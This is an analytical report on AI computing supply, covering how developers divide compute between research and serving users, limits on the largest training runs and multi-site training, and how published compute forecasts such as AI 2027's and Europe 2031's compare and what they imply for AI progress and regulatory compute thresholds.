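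OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic leans more towards research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So far, an 80 percent share for training looks too high, even if it includes all research.

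Most research compute doesn't go into the final run, the one that produces a released model. Developers also test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. They estimated the cost of each final run with this formula:

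cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

| Developer | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

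OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million, or 7 percent of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2024. A run that takes 80 percent of a developer's chips for 130 days uses 28 percent of the developer's compute for the year, four times OpenAI's share. The 7 percent is a share of spending, and it understates the final runs' share of the computation performed because chips used for experiments sit idle more often.

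The 7 percent reflects OpenAI's choices, while the 2024 study estimated what a developer could do. A developer could suspend its experiments for a few months to train one very large model, but it couldn't easily stop serving its users. A company with OpenAI's 2025 split could therefore give a single run about half its chips, rather than 80 percent.

Utilisation may also be lower than the usual 40 percent. For the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because producing the attempts is inference. Their article gives 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. A run that spent half its chip time at 40 percent utilisation and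 half at 10 percent would average 25 percent.

### How long developers can outgrow world supply

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew that year. Developers gain share partly through contracts for new chips. Anthropic has about $800 billion worth of contracts for TPUs and GPUs, according to Downing. Institutional investors lend money for part of this expansion, and Epoch AI found that they are more willing to lend because Broadcom and Google back some of the future payments.

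Developers can also increase their share of the world's compute without any new chip production, by taking over chips that others were using. Anthropic did this when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for a total of up to $15 billion a year.

A group's share can't grow forever. The time it takes to reach a given limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ current share) ÷ ln(group's growth ÷ world growth)

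OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18 percent of the operating stock at the end of 2025, and all five developers together had 38 percent. The next table assumes that their compute grows fourfold a year. The three growth rates for the world come from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and Li's figure for the latest year.

| World growth | OpenAI and Anthropic reach 50% | OpenAI and Anthropic reach 100% | All five reach 100% |
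|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | spring 2031 | late 2034 | early 2031 |
| 3-fold | mid-2029 | end of 2031 | spring 2029 |
| 2.6-fold | spring 2028 | end of 2029 | spring 2028 |

The developers' growth has to slow well before they hold all of the world's AI computing power, because other companies have long-term contracts for many of the chips and use them for work such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social media. At the latest world growth rate, five developers that each quadrupled their compute every year could keep that up for less than a year and a half.

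They may not all grow that fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing only threefold a year. If both companies' compute grew threefold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would need about seven years from the end of 2025 to reach half of the total. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, however, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar, while rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

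Anthropic's share still seems to be rising. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. At $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, that would pay for 3 to 4 gigawatts, two to three times what it had at the end of 2025.

Once developers can't increase their share of the world's computing power, their compute will grow only as fast as the total. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64, compared with about 18 for 2.6-fold annual growth. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after that point would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Slower growth wouldn't stop progress, because developers could still train new models on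 the chips they have.

### The largest known run

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100e in early 2025. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of that size would take these chips 72 days. Renting them for that long at $2 per H100e per hour would cost about $700 million.

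Larger training runs have probably taken place since Grok 4, but developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, and Epoch AI has had little data on them since early 2025. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

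The formula shows whether a developer has enough chips for that. A developer with 12 percent of the 42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2026 would have about 5 million.

| How the developer uses its chips | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 80% of them for 130 days, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 50% of them for 130 days, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 7% of a year's compute, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 8.8 × 10^27 |
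| 7% of a year's compute, 16-bit, 25% utilisation | 2.8 × 10^27 |

The trend value of 5 × 10^27 lies between the last two rows. A leading developer could therefore keep up with the trend by giving final training runs about the same share of its compute as OpenAI did in 2024. If it concentrated its chips on one model, it could do a run several times larger than the trend value.

Training runs have grown partly because they last longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year and would reach one year around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI treats one year as the limit because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer would usually do better to start later with newer ones.

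Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The slowdown could be larger and come sooner. In another analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and says growth could slow after 2027. Removing a third of fivefold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, leaves about 2.9-fold a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then run out of room to add chips sooner.

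### Splitting a run across sites

No single site has 5 million H100e, so the largest runs in the table would need several. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month in 16-bit arithmetic, enough for more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. In 130 days, that site could train a model with about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about ten such sites to finish in the same time.

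Developers can split a run because training works in batches. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its part of a batch of text. The sites then combine their results, adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and start the next batch. They only need to exchange data once per batch. Epoch AI's 2024 study modelled sites connected in a ring, where the exchange takes:

seconds per exchange = 2 × parameters × 8 bits ÷ bandwidth + 2 × signal delay

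The study used a deliberately long ring of 11,000 kilometres through the main American data centre regions. Light in optical fibre takes 55 milliseconds to travel around it once, or 110 milliseconds for the two trips each exchange requires. Sending a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single switch at 51.2 terabits a second takes another 5 seconds. At that pace, a 300-day run could process about 5 million batches.

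If a batch contains 60 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), the model can learn from about 3 × 10^14 tokens. A common rule of thumb is one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data, which gives about 15 trillion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. This calculation assumes the sites can send data and compute at the same time. The batch size is also uncertain because it is based on speculation about GPT-4.

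The limit on training compute rises almost in proportion to the bandwidth between sites. Doubling a model's parameters doubles both the data sent per batch and the number of batches, so total traffic and training compute both increase fourfold. Epoch AI expected developers to reach 4 to 20 petabits a second between sites by 2030 by using faster switches and putting 8 to 32 of them on each connection. That would allow training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

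The extra connections would be cheap compared with the chips. A 6,000-kilometre cable under the Atlantic, with a capacity of 200 terabits a second, cost $165 million. Twenty of them would provide 4 petabits a second for $3.3 billion, although the cost of cables on land may differ. The signal delay caused by distance limits the size of a run even less than bandwidth does. If delay were the only limit, the ring could support a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

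Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and developers also used multiple clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. These runs show that the method works in practice, but Epoch AI couldn't determine how far apart Gemini Ultra's data centres were. They may have been much closer together than the sites in the study's ring.

Delays in sending data between chips set another limit, even within one site. A model processes text in layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. Many chips share the work of each layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, and enlarging the batches helps only up to a point because very large ones teach the model little more than smaller ones. At some size, the delays alone would exceed the time available for the run. Epoch AI put that limit at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP with current networks, at least 15 times the compute in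 the opening example. Developers could raise it by connecting more chips directly to one another.

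## What the published forecasts predict and how they have fared

Most published forecasts cover one part of the supply chain, such as lithography or electricity, and few try to predict how much AI compute the world will have in total. The most detailed attempt accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

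Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. The rate is the product of two others:

growth in compute produced = growth in chip area × growth in performance per area = 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.23

Dean counted output by the area of silicon, so a package with two large dies counts about twice as much as an H100. He projected performance per area by extending a trend that Epoch AI had measured, and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with 2.4 times the silicon. Rubin was four times as fast in 16-bit and 8.8 times as fast in 8-bit, so the prediction was too high or too low depending on the format.

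To forecast chip area, Dean looked at packaging and memory, which he considered the scarcest inputs. Suppliers had announced plans to increase capacity about 1.6-fold a year. He thought they would exceed those plans and double capacity every year, but he divided that growth factor by 1.2 because larger packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He expected wafers to limit production only after 2027, when growth in chip output would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With performance per area still improving 1.35-fold, compute production would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

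The next table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later count of chips sold. The last two figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations based on the assumption that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of | Dean's forecast, H100e | Later count or extrapolation, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
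| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was very accurate. It almost exactly matches the 18.1 million in Epoch AI's first sales table and falls between the later figures of about 20 million sold and 16 million running.

Part of this accuracy was luck, because Dean's starting estimate was too high and his growth rate too low. He estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in the quarterly data that Emberson used. But he added 0.8 million for other designers, mostly Google, while the data include only 0.2 million for Google. He also counted about 2 million H100e from before 2023, compared with 0.3 million for 2022 in the data. These comparisons overstate the difference, since Epoch AI's count leaves out older chips and several designers in those years. Applying Dean's growth rate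 to the later count of 7 million for the end of 2024 would have given 16 million a year later, a fifth too low.

His forecast for the leading developer also did well. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. That implies 1.56 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 1.74 million. His forecast of who would own the compute looks worse so far. He expected Google's share of the world's compute to fall from 21 to 18 percent by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI has since estimated Google's share at about a quarter.

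The largest error was in electric power. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half the roughly 30 gigawatts that Europe 2031 cites from Epoch AI. He assumed 750 watts per H100e, but 30 gigawatts for 20 million H100e is 1,500 watts each. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the amount of compute but still be off by a factor of two on the power it needs.

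Dean also did not foresee a wafer shortage. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre wafers in 2023 and would need no more than about 40 percent in 2027, even if production doubled every year. But 3-nanometre wafers were already scarce in 2026. Compute still grew faster than he expected, partly because AI companies took wafers from makers of phones and PCs.

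Computing power also cost more than forecast. Dean's table puts 2026 spending on AI data centres at $600 billion and production at 25 million H100e, or $24,000 each. Dylan Patel's rough spending figure of $1 trillion and the extrapolated sales of 33 million H100e imply $30,000 each, although some of that trillion pays for equipment in later years.

AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress overall had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project was very unsure, but its best guess was that no company had clearly exceeded the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, and giving every prediction equal weight raises the average pace to 75 percent.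 By August, the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Europe 2031 and the lower figure for 2030

The AI Futures Project's 2025 spreadsheet also forecast 435 gigawatts for 2030. Dean's text alone would suggest a lower total of about 220 gigawatts at the end of 2030, assuming that additions grow 1.25-fold each year from the 33 gigawatts his table shows for 2027.

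Europe 2031, published in June 2026, builds on this work but expects slower growth, mainly because of EUV lithography. It forecasts a world stock of 373 gigawatts in 2031, with annual growth falling from about 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold.

An undated earlier draft of the same forecast explains the 373 figure. According to the draft, the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, due to appear in a forthcoming scenario, was 300 gigawatts in 2030, and a logistic curve extends this by one year. The published version omits the 300 and mentions only the project's "forthcoming work". The project does not seem to have published the 300 figure itself, so the reduction from 435 to 300 rests on another group's draft.

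The reduction is larger than those two figures suggest. The old forecast started from 15 gigawatts and implied 29-fold growth, while the new one starts from about 30 gigawatts and implies tenfold growth. If the project had corrected only the starting point, its figure for 2030 would have risen to 870 gigawatts.

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards a maximum. The following version passes through all three known points (30, 300 and 373 gigawatts), with t as the number of years since the start of 2026:

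stock = 460 ÷ (1 + 14.33 × 0.439^t)

| Start of | Stock | Growth over the next year | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 2.1-fold | 33 GW |
| 2027 | 63 GW | 1.9-fold | 59 GW |
| 2028 | 122 GW | 1.7-fold | 86 GW |
| 2029 | 208 GW | 1.4-fold | 92 GW |
| 2030 | 300 GW | 1.2-fold | 73 GW |
| 2031 | 373 GW | | |

On this reconstructed curve, the world adds fewer gigawatts in 2030 than in 2029, and the stock can never exceed 460 gigawatts. A shortage of EUV machines wouldn't have that effect, because it limits how much compute the world can add in a year, and that limit rises as ASML ships more machines. Retired chips could explain part of the drop in annual additions. The rest comes from the shape of the curve, so the forecast is probably too low for the years after 2030.

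The forecast also treats the fall in growth from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold as a slowdown already visible. EUV can't have caused that fall, because AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Much of the slowdown reflects the end of the rush for H100s in 2023.

The curve adds 33 gigawatts in the first year. The chips sold in 2026 need about 26 gigawatts if they are all B300s and somewhat more if many are older models, so the forecast is slightly high or about right.

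Europe 2031 also divides its 2031 world total of 373 gigawatts among regions. The United States has a little under 70 percent, China about 15 percent, Europe slightly over 5 percent and the rest of the world 11 percent. The European figure comes from a database of announced sites, which add up to almost 21 gigawatts. The figure for the rest of the world is less well supported, because it amounts to 41 gigawatts, while the large announced projects in those countries add up to 24. The forecast assumes that chip supply fixes the world total, so a more ambitious European policy would change only the shares. That assumption would no longer hold if power or construction became the tighter limit.

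### Would half of the EUV capacity be enough?

Europe 2031 checks its predicted total of 373 gigawatts against Patel's estimate for lithography. It calculates that the world's EUV machines could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. It calls half of that, 390 to 430 gigawatts, a conservative upper bound, and its prediction falls below that range.

The forecast requires the stock to grow by 343 gigawatts, which is feasible with six full years of production. Patel's machine numbers give about 850 gigawatts for 2026 to 2031 if each machine starts work the year after ASML ships it. But the growth rates in the forecast fit best if the 373 gigawatts exist at the start of 2031, which leaves only five years. AI's share of EUV capacity also starts well below half. Enverus put it at 20 to 25 percent in 2025. The table shows how both points affect the result.

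| AI's share of EUV passes | Machine numbers | 2026–2030 | 2026–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | Patel's | 320 GW | 424 GW |
| 50% throughout | ASML's newer plans | 346 GW | 472 GW |
| Rising evenly from 25% to 50% | Patel's | 255 GW | 340 GW |
| Rising evenly from 25% to 50% | ASML's newer plans | 280 GW | 385 GW |

Half of the capacity would be enough to meet the forecast by the end of 2031, but barely or not quite enough at the start of that year. If the share rises gradually, the forecast can be met only by the end of the year, with little to spare. Finished wafers also take months to become working data centres, and some new chips will replace old ones. The prediction is possible, but the EUV check supports it less than Europe 2031 suggests.

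### The main estimates side by side

Published figures for 2030 are easy to confuse because some describe everything in operation and others describe a single year's production. Financial forecasts are in dollars instead. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from AI infrastructure for training and inference to grow from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, with inference overtaking training in 2027.

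| What it describes | Author and date | Method | Amount | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected stock | Dean, April 2025 | growth in chip area and performance | 100 million H100e, 62 GW | end of 2027 |
| Expected stock | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | spreadsheet for AI 2027 | 435 GW | 2030 |
| Expected stock | AI Futures Project, revised, in Europe 2031's draft | unpublished | 300 GW | 2030 |
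| Expected stock | Europe 2031, June 2026 | logistic curve | 373 GW | 2031 |
| Expected electricity use, all data centres | IEA, 2026 | demand held back by supply bottlenecks | 950 TWh, or 108 GW on average | 2030 |
| Expected annual output | Enverus, in Haubert, June 2026 | EUV machines available for AI | 25 GW (18–35) | 2030 |
| Expected annual revenue | S&P Global, May 2026 | market forecast | $868 billion | 2030 |
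| Ceiling on annual output | Patel, March 2026 | every EUV pass used for AI | 207 GW | 2030 |
| Ceiling on one training run | Epoch AI, 2024 | growth in packaging and memory | 9 × 10^29 FLOP | 2030 |
| Ceiling on cumulative compute | Negele and colleagues, 2025 | shortage of skilled workers | 10^36 FLOP | 2034 |

Patel's figure of 207 gigawatts is the maximum production in a single year, while the 300 gigawatts the AI Futures Project expects is a stock built up over many years, so the two don't conflict.

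The forecasts differ widely when converted to gigawatts added per year. Europe 2031's curve adds about 73 gigawatts during 2030. Half of Patel's ceiling is 103 gigawatts. Enverus expects 25, or perhaps 50 if its figure leaves out cooling and other supporting equipment. If data centres of all kinds use half their capacity on average, the IEA's projection implies that they will add an average of about 21 gigawatts a year.

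The spending in the S&P forecast would pay for about 17 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. The forecast probably omits some of cloud companies' spending, so its growth rate of 31 percent a year is more informative than the amount it forecasts. That rate is far below the recent growth in capital expenditure.

### Which assumptions matter most

Assumed growth rates account for most of the spread, because small differences compound. The next table starts from the same 30 gigawatts each time.

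| Annual growth | Stock after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.25-fold, the IEA's average for electricity use by AI-focused data centres | 92 GW |
| Falling from 2.1-fold to 1.2-fold, as in Europe 2031 | 373 GW |
| 1.96-fold, as in the AI Futures Project's 2025 spreadsheet | 870 GW |
| 2.2-fold | 1,550 GW |

The growth rates differ because the forecasters expect different shortages. The IEA expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold back data centre construction soon. The AI Futures Project and Europe 2031 expect chip production to grow quickly until lithography limits it, and data centres to keep up. The IEA's growth rate already looks too low, given how much electricity the chips sold in 2026 could use.

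Forecasts that start from lithography differ mostly because they assume different numbers of EUV passes per gigawatt, and Patel's and Enverus's figures differ by a factor of about 2.5. AI's share of the passes matters less, since plausible values of 30 to 50 percent change the result by a factor of 1.7. Whether a gigawatt includes cooling and other equipment can change the result by a factor of two, and readers can't always tell which definition a forecaster used.

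### From compute to AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress need to know how much compute the leading developer has more than they need the world total. Dean assumed that the leader's share would grow 1.5-fold a year. With world compute growing 2.25-fold a year, the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, when it would reach 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents.

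In the scenario, the leading company spends about 35 percent of its compute on research experiments, 20 percent on generating training data, 20 percent on training runs and 20 percent on serving customers. Only 6 percent goes to running the AI researchers, which is enough for about a million copies that think 50 times as fast as a person. With half the compute divided the same way, the company could run half as many copies, or the same number at half the speed. It would also have half as much compute for experiments, which would probably hurt more. A company short of compute could double the share for AI researchers by cutting other uses slightly, but doubling the share for experiments would require much larger cuts because they already take more than a third of the total.

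Dean said that his sections on production and distribution were largely independent of the scenario, but that the later sections depended on its rapid progress. The supply forecast can therefore be accurate even if AI develops much more slowly than in the scenario.

The AI Futures Project later estimated how far a slowdown in supply growth would delay the scenario. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Accounting for slower growth in training compute and research staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is only about six months to a year because most of the expected slowdown comes later.

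### The argument for slower progress after about 2028

The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the world's supply, because developers have spent more, taken a larger share of the world's chips and trained for longer. They can't keep increasing any of these indefinitely, and Epoch AI's argument about longer lead times is another reason to expect slower growth. Once these increases stop, developers' compute can grow only as fast as supply, or about 1.7-fold a year by Dean's estimate.

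Training compute would increase another 1,000-fold in 4.3 years if it grew fivefold a year, but in 13 years if it grew 1.7-fold a year. If AI progress depended only on training compute, the lower growth rate would slow it to about a third of its pace.

Dean predicts that the slowdown will begin after 2027, while Europe 2031 spreads it over the whole period to 2031. Sales of compute don't show a slowdown yet.

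Better algorithms are the most important reason to expect a milder slowdown, because they let developers get more from the same chips. Researchers multiply the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". The next table assumes, for illustration, that this efficiency now triples every year.

| Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
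|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 5.1-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.7-fold | 2-fold | 3.4-fold | 5.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 6.5-fold | 11-fold | 2.9 |

If algorithms keep improving at a steady rate, the slowdown is much milder than it looks from training compute alone. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower growth in supply could also slow algorithmic progress, as in the third row.

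The last row shows the opposite case, in which AI makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast. The number comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who apply it to AI progress as a whole. They start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes most of the increase to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI that makes human researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That would be before the limits on supply take full effect.

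Their conclusion depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their forecasts have changed considerably. In August, three of them gave median dates from November 2027 to January 2030 for an earlier milestone, AI that can fully automate coding. Even if the group is right about 2027, automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, so chip supply would affect how fast they could improve AI afterwards.

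Another possible reply is that better chips provide more compute per wafer. Counts of H100e miss some of the gains, such as the extra inference capacity for AI agents that Li measured. Those gains help much more with running models, including any that do research, than with training them. Dean expected AI-designed chips to have only a small effect by the end of 2027, raising average performance per area to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated chip research, which makes its forecasts slower than they would otherwise be.

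Developers can also take compute from other users, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could do. Suppose a leading developer has 20 percent of the total at the end of 2027, as Dean predicted, and its share keeps growing 1.5-fold a year. Its compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, but its share would pass 50 percent in early 2030 and reach 100 percent by the end of 2031. Taking compute from others therefore delays the slowdown by two or three years at most.

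Moving chips from serving users to training may also be harder than it sounds. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer that shifts chips to training would turn away paying customers, whose money it needs to buy more chips.

Growth in training compute seems likely to slow around the end of the decade. It is less certain that AI progress will slow too, because that depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much of that improvement itself requires compute. Scarce chips will most probably make progress depend more on research and less on scale.

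### How many models will exceed regulatory thresholds

Supply forecasts also matter for regulation, because some laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would pass various thresholds, counting only notable ones, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task.

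The projection first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each year:

largest run = spending on the cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

It then assigns compute to the year's other models, using the historical pattern in which a few are close to the largest and most are far smaller. Finally, it draws a projected number of models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold. The table shows the results for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to pass that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

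| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| of which with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The counts leave out many models. Versions trained from the same base count as one model, as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 do. For thresholds far below the largest runs, the true number could be four times as high. The projection for 2027 is also hard to check without published figures for training compute.

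Epoch AI lowered the spending assumed in its median and aggressive scenarios because the first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples each year until 2030, then grows only 20 percent a year because power and chip production become constraints.

A larger shortfall would reduce the count of models above 10^26 FLOP surprisingly little. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so if every model had half the projected compute, each level of compute would arrive about five and a half months late. Because the count roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030, that delay would lower it by roughly a quarter.

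| Compute per model, relative to the projection | Delay | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| As projected | none | 235 |
| Half | 5–6 months | at least 170 |
| One tenth | 18 months | at least 84 |

These are minimum figures because the calculation also delays growth in the number of models, which a chip shortage would not necessarily do. The shortage has little effect because the largest runs in 2030 would be thousands of times above the threshold, and many smaller runs would still pass it. A shortage would matter far more for a threshold close to the size of the largest runs.

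A chip shortage might also affect developers unequally. A $200 billion cluster would need about 9 gigawatts at the hardware costs in Pilz and colleagues' projection. That is 3 percent of a 300-gigawatt world stock, or 10 percent of a 90-gigawatt one, so the richest developer could probably still build it. Smaller developers would have to train with less computing power or give up. A shortage would then reduce the number of companies near the frontier more than the size of the largest model. Far more models would still exceed a fixed regulatory threshold in 2030 than in 2026, but a few companies would produce a larger share of them.
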